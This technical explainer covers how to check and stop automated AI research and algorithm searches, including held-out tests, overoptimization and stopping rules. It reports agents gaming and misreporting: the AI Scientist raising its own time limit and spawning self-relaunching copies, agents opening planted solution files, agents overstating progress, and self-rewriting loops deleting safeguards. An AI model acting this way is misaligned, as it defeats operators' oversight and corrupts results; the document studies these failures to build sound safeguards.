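On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, based on the repository, that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

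The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

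Press coverage of the withdrawal does not make clear whether the three manuscripts had Lean code. They probably had none for the results that failed. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the flawed argument, and if the code had proved the same theorems in a different way, OpenAI could have repaired the text instead of withdrawing it.

The overall share of results with Lean proofs is a poor guide to how many of the results a particular reader needs have one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. When results build on one another, operators can also start with those that the most others depend on, since an error there spreads furthest.

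Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The failures matter because the number of false results depends on the number of attempts. If the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, it would add about 36 false results to the collection. The same problem arises when an algorithm search reports its best program but not how many runs it took.

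### Exact checks of an output

When a search produces a single object, such as a packing of 26 circles, anyone can run an exact check on the published centres and radii without having to trust the program that found them. Passing the check doesn't show that the packing is the best possible, or that the program would do well with 27 circles.

Some programs give answers that users can check one at a time. If a 3-SAT solver returns true-or-false values, a few lines of code can confirm that they satisfy every condition in the formula. A claim that no solution exists is harder to check, but many modern solvers can write out a proof of it for a separate program to verify. Operators can then use a solver that nobody has proved correct, because the check will reject a wrong answer. They still need tests to find out how often the solver runs out of time.

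### Reruns by another team

Other programs have no exact check because their results vary from run to run. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, searched for better reinforcement learning algorithms, which train software to act by trial and error. They fully trained five finalists from each search with three random seeds and reported the one with the best average. They also reloaded each winner and compared it with the initial program to check that the system had not silently fallen back to that program.

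The average return improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. But on a task in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, the winning algorithm's returns in three runs were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their average, 964.7, is about 141 times the initial program's 6.8, although two of the three runs scored below 6.8. A team that trained the winning algorithm once would probably conclude that it had learned nothing. The algorithm can sometimes learn the task, which may be an advance, but a ratio of averages is a poor way to describe that result.

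A rerun should use new seeds, because the original three were also used to choose the winner from the finalists. Outsiders cannot do this for RLDiscover yet, because Li and colleagues plan to release their code only after a venue accepts the paper.

### The Philadelphia Fed's forecasting search

A test set opened only once avoids the problems of reusing the same items. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used one to check rules that coding agents had found for forecasting economic growth in the euro area. Each rule combines the predictions of 23 forecasters into one, a task where a simple average is known to be hard to beat.

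The search used four files:

- fixed instructions, which stated the goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 experiments
- a frozen evaluator, which ran each rule on past data and returned its typical error
- one script, the only file that the agent was allowed to edit
- a log, in which the agent recorded every experiment before deciding whether to keep the change

In three independent runs, Claude Code agents carried out 661 experiments. They kept 149 changes and discarded 504, and the other eight experiments crashed. The search used data through 2016. Shin assembled the figures for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had finished, then scored the final rules on them.

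The table gives each rule's error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Rule | Search data | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 | 2017–2025, rebuilt dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.946 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.962 |

The rules from runs 1 and 2 had a much smaller advantage on the new data. Run 2's improvement fell from 49% to 19%, and run 1's from 14% to about 5%. The rule from run 3 had scored better than run 1's during the search, but it did worse than the simple average on the new data. An operator with only the search scores would have had no reason to choose run 1 over run 3.

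Even the two successes are uncertain, because the new data cover only 36 quarters. If the rules were no better than the simple average, results this good would occur about 13% of the time for run 2 and 18% for run 1. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from the original sources, the results of runs 1 and 2 hardly changed, but run 3's rule went from 9% worse than the average to 4% better. So there is no good evidence for run 3's rule, but the test doesn't establish that the rule is bad.

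The log records how each search reached its rule. The instructions were to tune one forecasting method and not combine it with others, but they also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. In run 2, the agent replaced the original method with a ranking of forecasters plus a correction based on the latest error. Without that correction, the final algorithm's relative error on the new data was 0.990, so the correction accounted for nearly all of its advantage. No automatic check could have enforced the instruction to stay with one method, because the evaluator scored any script that produced a forecast.

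Even if the test set is sealed, the language model may have learned from its training data how the economy developed after 2016, and it could have favoured rules that suit those years. Shin therefore calls the holdout "a guardrail rather than proof". Forecasting figures that nobody has published yet would avoid this problem, but the operators would have to wait for the results.

The set also loses its value once it influences a choice. This happens if the operators pick run 2's rule because of its 19% improvement, for example, or change run 3's rule and test it again. Operators who expect to need a second attempt should seal several sets at the start and open one at a time.

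### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Testing on different kinds of data can reveal failures that more of the same data would miss. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes searches for training methods that would each reduce one of ten faults in language models, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. In each search, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

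The search score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gaps scored zero rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

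Chen and colleagues then checked the results in three ways:

1. They used a separate benchmark for each fault, which the agents never saw. The top method of the search beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults.
2. They applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the separate benchmark persisted.
3. They ran Petri, a tool that puts a model into simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length, and so did the larger models.

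The researchers used results on the separate benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to put through the second and third checks, so that benchmark could no longer serve as a final test of the chosen methods. No choice depended on Petri, so it could still be used for that purpose. Operators can do the same by using one held-out set to choose between finalists and another to report the result.

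Beating an untrained model is a fairly low bar, so the three checks are better evidence that the methods work than of how well they work. The agents' best methods also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which there were human proposals. But the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. The researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The variety of benchmarks in the search seems to have mattered as well, since the result did not generalise when the agents optimised only one.

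### Replaying a search with EvoTrace

A final test shows whether the winning algorithm works, but not whether the search found a new idea or only better constants for an old one. This matters to anyone who wants to build on the result or decide whether another long search is worth the money. Pelleriti and colleagues published their 121 recorded runs as the EvoTrace dataset, along with software that can restart a search from any recorded point and change one thing at a time.

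One experiment tested how much tuning contributed, using 36 programs from the middle of searches on mathematical tasks. A standard optimiser adjusted each program's numerical constants without changing its structure, using only 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of the 36. Fifteen tuned programs were compared with the final winner of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. One task was to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The search had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning an earlier program raised the score to 0.886.

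The later iterations of these searches therefore added little beyond what a small amount of tuning could achieve. But the programs from the middle of a run may already contain the new idea. Operators can check this by tuning the initial program in the same way. If the tuned program matches the search's best one, the search has probably found only better constants. If it falls far short, the structural changes mattered.

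Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a search and gave each one to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original score. An outside team is unlikely to get the same program back, but it can check whether the same prompts lead to similarly good programs or whether the original result was luck.

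The test for overfitting used programming contests with both public and private tests. The searches had seen only the public scores. Among 30 combinations of search system and problem, the private result improved along with the public result in nine, got worse in nine and stayed the same in twelve. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

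### Reading the winner

Reading the winning program can help explain why a search produced the score it did. One RLDiscover search improved a simulated four-legged robot's return by only 1.4%, which could have meant that the task had no room for improvement. Li and colleagues read the winner and found that three of its five components were unchanged. It also lacked a change found in nearly every other winner. They concluded that the search had explored too little, restarted it from a stronger program and got an improvement of 27.3%.

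Reading a program's code is weaker evidence of whether it works than testing it on new data, so a reader's suspicions are best used to decide what to test next. Run 1 of the forecasting study produced a rule that weighted forecasters by their two most recent errors, raised to the 14th power, after trying powers between 2 and 20. The rule kept part of its advantage on new data, although a careful reader would suspect that this constant fits only the search data.

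### What outsiders need to repeat the checks

Publishing the final program and its score lets others test the program, but not the search that produced it. For that they need:

- the task description, evaluator, initial program and settings, including software versions, time limits and hardware
- the exact model version and every prompt, with the examples it contained
- the full source code of every candidate, including rejected ones, and a record of its parents
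- the evaluator's raw output, including errors and running times
- the number of runs and attempts, including those that failed
- the date on which the operators built the final test set, and every occasion on which they used it

EvoTrace includes nearly all of this for each run, and Pelleriti and colleagues excluded any search that they could not rerun against its original evaluator. Their replays needed the complete prompts, and the tuning tests needed the source code of programs that the search had long since replaced. Shin's public archive contains the logs and final code but not all the intermediate versions, so outsiders can follow the search but cannot recalculate every score.

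The records are more convincing if nobody can rewrite them. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training began, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not change it to fit the result. OpenAI is keeping earlier versions of its manuscripts public when it corrects them. Operators can protect a sealed test set by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before the search starts. Nobody can learn anything useful about the contents from the hash as long as the file is too varied to guess. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that the operators did not change the test after seeing the winner.

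## Signals that should stop the search

Checks on the final algorithm can reject a bad winner, but by then the search has already spent its budget. A *halting condition* is a rule, fixed in advance, that pauses or ends the search when it is met. An unattended search needs four:

| Halting condition | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spent budget | The search reaches a limit on programs, time or money | It has produced 10,000 candidates |
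| No further progress | Gains have become too small to be worth the cost | The best program has gained under 2 points in the last 4,000 candidates |
| Divergence | The search score rises while held-out performance stalls or falls | The search score goes from 78 to 83 and the held-out score from 73 to 69 |
| An event that should never happen | One observation proves that a check or a barrier has failed | A packing scores above the proven limit |

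### AlphaEvolve's run limits

The reference manual for AlphaEvolve's cloud service, from Google Cloud, lists three settings that end or pause an experiment:

- `maxPrograms` is the number of programs to generate and evaluate, from 2 to 100,000. The default is 100.
- `maxDuration` is the total running time. The default is 24 hours and the maximum seven days.
- `idleTimeout` pauses the experiment after a period of inactivity, at most two hours in the global region and five in the US and EU regions.

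The program and time limits are budgets. The idle limit is useful when the customer's evaluator crashes and stops returning scores, but it doesn't detect a lack of progress, because a search that produces thousands of useless programs is still active. An experiment can also end as "failed", but only because of technical faults such as rejected credentials or repeated crashes.

None of these settings detects divergence or an impossible score, so customers have to keep held-out results in their own software and stop the experiment from there. If they submitted a held-out score as an extra metric, it would become part of the search score, because the service maximises every metric it receives.

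### When more search brings no more progress

Waiting until the search stops finding new best programs can take far too long. *EVIL* (2026) describes a search for programs that predict event sequences and time series. One run lasted 800 iterations instead of the usual 100. It found 21 new best programs on the validation set, and the last was about 400 lines long. The validation gains were tiny, and accuracy on the test set did not noticeably improve.

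No fixed number of iterations suits every search. On a task about serving language models, Oved and colleagues found that with a budget of 8,000 candidates, EvoX did best at 60 iterations per run and OpenEvolve at 171. With a budget of 800, the best values were 196 for EvoX and 22 for OpenEvolve. The differences in score were often very small, so these best values are uncertain.

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, replace the fixed number with a statistical test. It asks whether a new candidate can still be expected to beat the incumbent by at least 1 point on average. The test works like the e-values in acceptance rules, except that the gambler now bets *against* improvement. For each validation item, the wealth is multiplied by

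1 + λ × (0.01 − X)

where X is 1 if only the candidate solves the item, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The stake λ can be 0.2, for example. A loss for the candidate then multiplies the wealth by 1.202, a win by 0.802 and a tie by 1.002. With 200 items per round, eight rounds of nothing but ties bring the wealth above 20, and the search stops.

A single gambler would lose almost all their money in good early rounds and so be slow to react later. The method therefore starts a new bet in every round and tracks the largest. The round in which the largest bet began is also an estimate of when progress ended, so the method returns the incumbent from just before that round.

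Yin and colleagues evaluated this stopping test on systems that rewrite an agent's instructions. On a question-answering benchmark, the test stopped a 40-round run after round 4 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.4% on 1,400 unseen questions, compared with 82.0% for the full run, and stopping early used 91.6% fewer tokens. On a spreadsheet benchmark where accuracy kept rising, from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, the test never stopped the run.

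In round 16 of another run, the full search accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which exploited an uneven answer key. The stopping test had already signaled a stop at round 8. It avoided the exploit partly by luck, because it had detected only that gains had ended. If the same instruction had appeared in round 3, the test would have counted the jump in validation accuracy as progress.

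This test needs two changes before an algorithm search can use it. First, the threshold of 20 guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 20 rounds on average. The chance of a false alarm over N rounds is at most N divided by the threshold, so guaranteeing a chance of at most 5% over 1,000 rounds requires a threshold of 20,000. Second, the test measures the average candidate. Many algorithm searches advance through rare successes while most candidates are worse than the incumbent, and the test would stop such a search almost immediately. Operators could instead compare the best program after each block of 500 candidates with the best one before that block.

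### Stagnation mistaken for progress

A coding agent's summaries of its own progress are a poor basis for deciding whether to continue a search. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. The sign-ups came from simulated visitors on a separate network that the agent could not reach. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

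Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six cycles each. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Basis for keeping a change | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and the changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

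The last method cannot lower the measured number, because it keeps only changes that raise it. The other two methods did produce losses. Of the changes that the stronger model accepted, 44% lowered sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. On another task, where the files showed whether the site met a list of requirements, the same model accepted no useless changes. It could judge progress when it could see the evidence, but it could not predict how visitors would react. The experiment is small, but it supports letting only a new measurement, and not an agent's report, reset the count of rounds without progress.

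Even a measured score can hide a collapse in one of the things it combines. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for finding symptoms in medical records. For a symptom present in 3% of cases, it reached 95% accuracy while detecting none of those cases. A stopping rule should therefore track the parts of a score, such as the share of real cases found, as well as the total.

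### The rise-then-fall curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Developers use these predicted ratings as the score in training.

Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller models, and then scored those answers with the large model. The large model's score, which represented the true goal, rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

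In the simplest version, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true score then follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example:

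| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six. The formula, fitted to selections from up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

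Gao, Schulman and Hilton also explain why luck alone should not produce a fall. If a score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher score still raises the expected true value, but by less than the increase in score. A sustained fall is therefore evidence of another cause, such as a score that omits part of the goal. Operators don't know α and β for an algorithm search, so they can't calculate the peak in advance and have to look for it in held-out scores.

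### EvalStop

A simple way to detect the peak is to stop after two declines in a row. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this rule for computing clusters where many customers train language models. After each evaluation, EvalStop compares the job's held-out score with the previous one. If the score falls twice in a row, EvalStop ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the best saved version.

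The published results come from simulated model-training jobs, not real training or algorithm searches. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs trained a model against a reward model. For 60% of these, the simulator made the held-out score peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fall. For the others, the score rose to the end, apart from noise. The table compares EvalStop with rules that stop a job at a fixed time or when its training loss (the error that training minimises) levels off.

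| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop: two held-out declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Fixed time: halfway through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Fixed time: 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss plateau: under 2% improvement over three readings | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

The fixed-time rules save the most compute because they stop every job that uses a reward model, including the healthy ones. The plateau rule does badly because the training loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and diverging jobs. A search score is also a weak stopping signal, since it can level off or keep climbing whether or not the programs are getting better.

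EvalStop's false-alarm rate of 1.5% is probably too low. A rule that stops every reward-model job should have a false-alarm rate of 100% on the healthy ones, but its rate is listed as 64.5%. That figure makes sense if the calculation also counts the simulator's other job types, which never diverge. EvalStop's rate on healthy reward-model jobs alone would then be about 1.5/64.5, or 2.3%.

Noise in the held-out score makes the rule less reliable. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5 points, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%, and false alarms rose to 7.2%. At 12 points, the rule missed 30% of diverging jobs.

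The right number of declines depends on how often the job is evaluated. The simulator took a reading after every 15% of a job, so few readings remained after the peak. Requiring three declines cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and requiring four cut it to 2. The two-decline rule saved 24.1% of the planned compute with readings every 5% of a job and 0.7% with readings every 30%.

### Two declines in a worked example

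Suppose operators test the incumbent on 400 held-out items at five points in a search, with these results in percent:

| Reading | Search score | Held-out score | Gap | Declines in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 74 | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 78 | 73 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 71 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 83 | 69 | 14 | 2 |

The two-decline rule stops the search at the fifth reading and keeps the third program. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If the readings are independent, the standard error of the fall from 73 to 69 is

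√(0.73 × 0.27/400 + 0.69 × 0.31/400) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The fall of 4 points is only 1.25 times as large, and two equally good programs would show a fall of that size about 11% of the time.

Comparing the programs item by item can give a clearer answer. Suppose they get different results on 40 of the 400 items, and the third program wins 28 of these and the fifth wins 12. If the two programs were equally good, the third would win 28 or more of the 40 less than 1% of the time. But the third program was chosen for the comparison because it had the highest score, so some of its lead is probably luck.

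The order of the readings adds little evidence. If held-out performance is flat and the readings differ only by independent noise, all six orders of three readings are equally likely, so there is a one-in-six chance of two declines in a row. The chance of such a false alarm rises to 52% within six readings, 77% within ten and 97% within 20. EvalStop had few false alarms in the simulator partly because the healthy jobs there kept improving and had only about six readings each. Algorithm searches, by contrast, often have long flat stretches.

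The rule can also miss wild swings, because a score that alternates between high and low never falls twice in a row, so the counter keeps resetting. In the medical study, the share of cases found on the validation set swung between 100% and zero. A better rule compares each reading with the best earlier one and requires the difference to exceed the noise, or uses a sequential test.

### Correlation and gap measures

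Other measures of divergence combine the search score and the true score in a single number. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed while accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Most answers had grown to the length limit and lacked the required final line with "Yes" or "No".

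Their first measure is a rolling correlation between the rewarded score and the true score over the most recent W results, here 128. A value near 1 means the two scores move together, and a value near or below zero means they don't. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.96 over the first three readings and −0.99 over the last three.

Correlation doesn't reflect the size of a change. If the held-out score had fallen by 0.02 points each time instead of 2, the last correlation would still be −0.99. Correlation also can't show when a divergence began if it was there from the start. In the legal experiment, the correlation stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.02 because the reward had never depended on correct answers.

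Their second measure, the regret gap, subtracts the rise in the true score from the rise in the rewarded score, after putting both on the same scale:

gap = (p_t − p_0) − α × (g_t − g_0)

Here p is the smoothed rewarded score and g is the smoothed true score. The constant α is the covariance of p and g divided by the variance of g, both calculated over the first 10% of training. Suppose the first two readings of the worked example stand in for that period. The search score rises by 4 between them and the held-out score by 3, so α = 4/3. The gap is then 0 at the second reading, 2.7 at the third, 8.3 at the fourth and 13 at the fifth.

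The gap measures the size of the divergence, but it relies on both scores improving together during the warm-up. They probably did not in Sahoo and Shenk's own experiment. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, within the first 10% of the run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose. Operators should check by hand that both scores rise during the warm-up before relying on α.

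A third measure, meant to detect answers that merely looked professional, failed outright because it depended mostly on length, which the reward also encouraged. After training, almost every answer scored near the maximum, so the measure could no longer separate good answers from bad. A signal for stopping a search should depend as little as possible on what the search score rewards.

### Events that should never happen

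Some signals justify stopping the search the first time they occur, without a statistical test. In circle packing, a score above the limit set by the area of the square proves that the evaluator is wrong. One occurrence is also enough if the evaluator's files change during a run or a request from the isolated process reaches the internet.

Operators can also plant a secret that the agent should never be able to obtain. Park and Choi stored a secret string on the server that measured sign-ups, and confirmed at the start of every run that the agent could not fetch it. Their software was set to abort the experiment if the string appeared in the agent's output or files. It searched them after every cycle and never found the string.

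A planted shortcut is a tempting file that an agent can open but does not need. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, by Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, each of 89 tasks has a folder with the correct solution and the tests, and software logs every access to these files. Each log entry is a real access, so a reviewer doesn't have to interpret it. But agents can cheat in ways the log doesn't record, so an empty log does not prove that an agent didn't cheat.

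When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of sessions. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a ban on reading files with solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general instruction. Among sessions in which agents opened the files after a general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the session, so stopping at the first access would often avoid most of the session.

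Stopping the whole search every time an agent opens a planted file would be impractical, because at a rate of 15.9%, a search with 338 agent sessions would stop about 54 times. It makes more sense to discard the candidate when an agent opens a planted file in its own working folder, and to stop the search only when something opens a file that the isolation should have made unreachable. Operators should first check that backups and ordinary text searches don't trigger the log. The planted solution should also be wrong in a recognisable way, so that copying it can't raise a score.

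*BAITBENCH* (2026) instead plants the shortcut in the data. It works on the public part of a dataset but not on the held-out part, so an agent that uses it scores much higher on the public part. In a scheduling task, operators could number the transactions so that sorting by number gives an excellent schedule on the selection set and a poor one on the held-out set. This is best done in a short trial before launch, since the shortcut would mislead the real search.

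### Separate data for stopping and for the final test

If held-out items determine when a search stops, they also help determine which program it returns. That program's score on those items is too high, for the same reason any winning score is. In the worked example, the third program's 73% is therefore not a fair estimate of how well it will do in use.

Saving all readings until the end does not avoid this problem. *EliteTable* (2026) describes a program search that stored the winner of each generation and tested the winners on new episodes only after the search finished. Held-out performance sometimes declined partway through, so the last program may not be the best. Anyone who uses these results to choose an earlier program needs to measure that program on another set of episodes.

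Before launch, operators should divide the held-out items into a *monitoring set*, which they can use to decide when to stop, and a final test set, which stays sealed until they have chosen the program. Yin and colleagues did this when they used validation items to stop runs and measured the returned versions on unseen items.

### A complete stopping rule

Suppose a search may produce up to 10,000 candidates, each scored as right or wrong on 256 selection items. The operators have another 3,000 items, 1,000 each for monitoring, confirmation and final testing. In trial runs, two good programs got different results on about 10% of items, so the standard error of the difference between their scores on 1,000 items is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 percentage point.

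| Condition | Checked | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| An event that should never happen | With every candidate | A score above the proven limit, a changed evaluator file, or any access to a planted file outside the candidate's reach |
| Divergence | Every 500 candidates | The incumbent is at least 3 points below the best earlier program on the monitoring set *and* at least 2 points below it on the confirmation set |
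| No further progress | Every 500 candidates, from the ninth reading | The best monitoring score is less than 2 points higher than it was eight readings ago |
| Spent budget | Continuously | 10,000 candidates or five days |

The search never receives the monitoring or confirmation scores. If divergence stops the search, the operators keep the best earlier program and measure it on the final test set.

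The confirmation set makes false alarms for divergence rare. In a flat series of 20 independent readings, about 0.2 readings on average fall 3 points or more below the best earlier one. The confirmation score then falls by 2 points or more only 2.3% of the time, because the set's items played no part in choosing the programs. A false stop therefore happens in fewer than one run in 200. Someone has to investigate it and the search is delayed, but no programs are lost.

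If the incumbent is truly 4 points worse than the earlier program, the rule detects this at that reading about 82% of the time. A miss wastes at least another 500 candidates, or 5% of the budget, and can waste more if the incumbent stays the same, because retesting the same program on the same items adds no information.

The 20 readings take 20,000 single-item evaluations, less than 1% of the 2.56 million that the search itself uses. Reading every 250 candidates instead would add 20,000 more, enough to score 78 candidates, and would detect a fall about 125 candidates earlier on average. The extra readings would save more evaluations than they use, on average, only if the chance of divergence is above about 60%. They are easier to justify if writing candidates is expensive, but they also create more chances for a false alarm.

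The limit on time without progress is harder to set, because stopping too early may miss a discovery. Waiting longer on a single run doesn't guarantee success either, since only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found its record set of 512 points. Operators can set the limit at about twice the longest pause before a real improvement in their trial runs. If the limit still ends a run early, they can use the rest of the budget for a new one.

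## Carrying out a stop and deciding when to restart

A stopping rule only helps if something enforces it. If the search can edit the code that enforces the rule, it can change the rule, deliberately or by accident.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

In August 2024 Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes papers about them. Each experiment had a time limit. The announcement, *The AI Scientist*, reports that when one experiment ran too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, adds that the edit raised the limit from two hours to four.

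In another run, the generated code included a command to relaunch itself. Each copy started more copies until someone had to intervene by hand, according to the accompanying paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024). A third run saved its model after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. The system had run with little isolation, and the paper recommends containers, restricted internet access and storage limits.

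A time limit that generated code can raise is unreliable, whatever the reason for the edit. The edit here need not reflect a wish to escape, since commenters who read the released code found no instruction to leave the limit alone, and programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the limit. The published screenshots also don't show whether the edited limit was the one that ended experiments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a later version of the system, which runs each experiment as a separate process that can use only its own working folder.

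A limit in the agent's instructions is even weaker. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a coding agent that tunes medical models in a loop. Its instructions are to kill any experiment that runs more than ten minutes over its budget and never to stop before a set number of rounds. If the agent loses count, the instructions provide no other way to end the loop.

Candidates may be able to change a limit kept in a separate file if it is loaded into the process they run in. In *AI Finds A Way*, Alex Novikov of Google DeepMind recalls FunSearch candidates that changed global variables and overwrote the expected answer in memory. They could have changed a stop flag or a candidate counter in the same way.

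### A controller outside the search

A separate program, the controller, should check the halting condition. It should run under an account that neither the candidates nor the coding agents can use. The controller reads scores directly from the evaluator's log. It also holds the access key for the language model and has permission to end candidate processes, so it can stop the search without relying on the search program to stop itself.

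The controller can crash too. If a stop depends on the controller sending a command, a crash leaves the search running unsupervised. It is safer for the controller to give the search permission to run for ten minutes at a time. If the controller crashes, it can't renew the permission, and the search stops within ten minutes. This will sometimes interrupt a healthy search, but a healthy search is easy to restart.

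Automatic recovery can undo a stop. Park and Choi recommend a scheduler that restarts dead agent sessions, which is useful after a crash. The scheduler would also restart a session that the controller had just ended, so the controller must switch off the scheduler before ending the session.

### How overlapping safeguards disappear

Operators usually have several stops, such as a time limit, a spending cap and a limit on the number of processes. If the search can edit these stops, operators may not notice that one is gone, because the others still work. For example, the search could delete the time limit and then the spending cap without visible harm while the process limit still works.

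*Masked Erosion* studied this problem in two environments with agents that rewrite their own instructions. In one, an agent's notes sometimes contained another user's working password, and four written safeguards were meant to keep the agent from using it. In the other, four safeguards were meant to keep an agent from deleting files still in use. The researchers measured harm under all 16 combinations of the four safeguards and called a combination protected if the agent did harm in at most 5% of runs.

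They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of these, the change proposed in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. The acceptance rule typically compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

In the password environment, either of two safeguards alone was enough to protect the main model. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. A check with four trap tasks would detect a deletion that left the agent protected about 6% of the time. The table shows the results for six loops per rule, including results from when the researchers gave the final instructions to a weaker model.

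| Acceptance rule | Extra harm tests | Loops that ended unprotected | Password misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Greedy, but no new harm on the trap tasks | None | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus a large harm test | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus a harm test with each safeguard removed in turn | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Sign test | None | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

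The large harm test kept every loop safe with the original model but still allowed redundant safeguards to be removed. The weaker model relied mainly on one safeguard, so it did harm when that safeguard was missing.

The sign test did best here because these safeguards barely affected the task score, so deleting them brought no real gain to detect. It failed when safeguards lowered the score substantially. In the file environment with a tight limit on steps, the main model solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none, so deleting a safeguard brought a real gain and the deletion passed the sign test. Using more test tasks made this worse. When one safeguard lowered the score by about 15 points, all six loops with 40 tasks per decision lost their protection, while all six with 20 tasks kept it.

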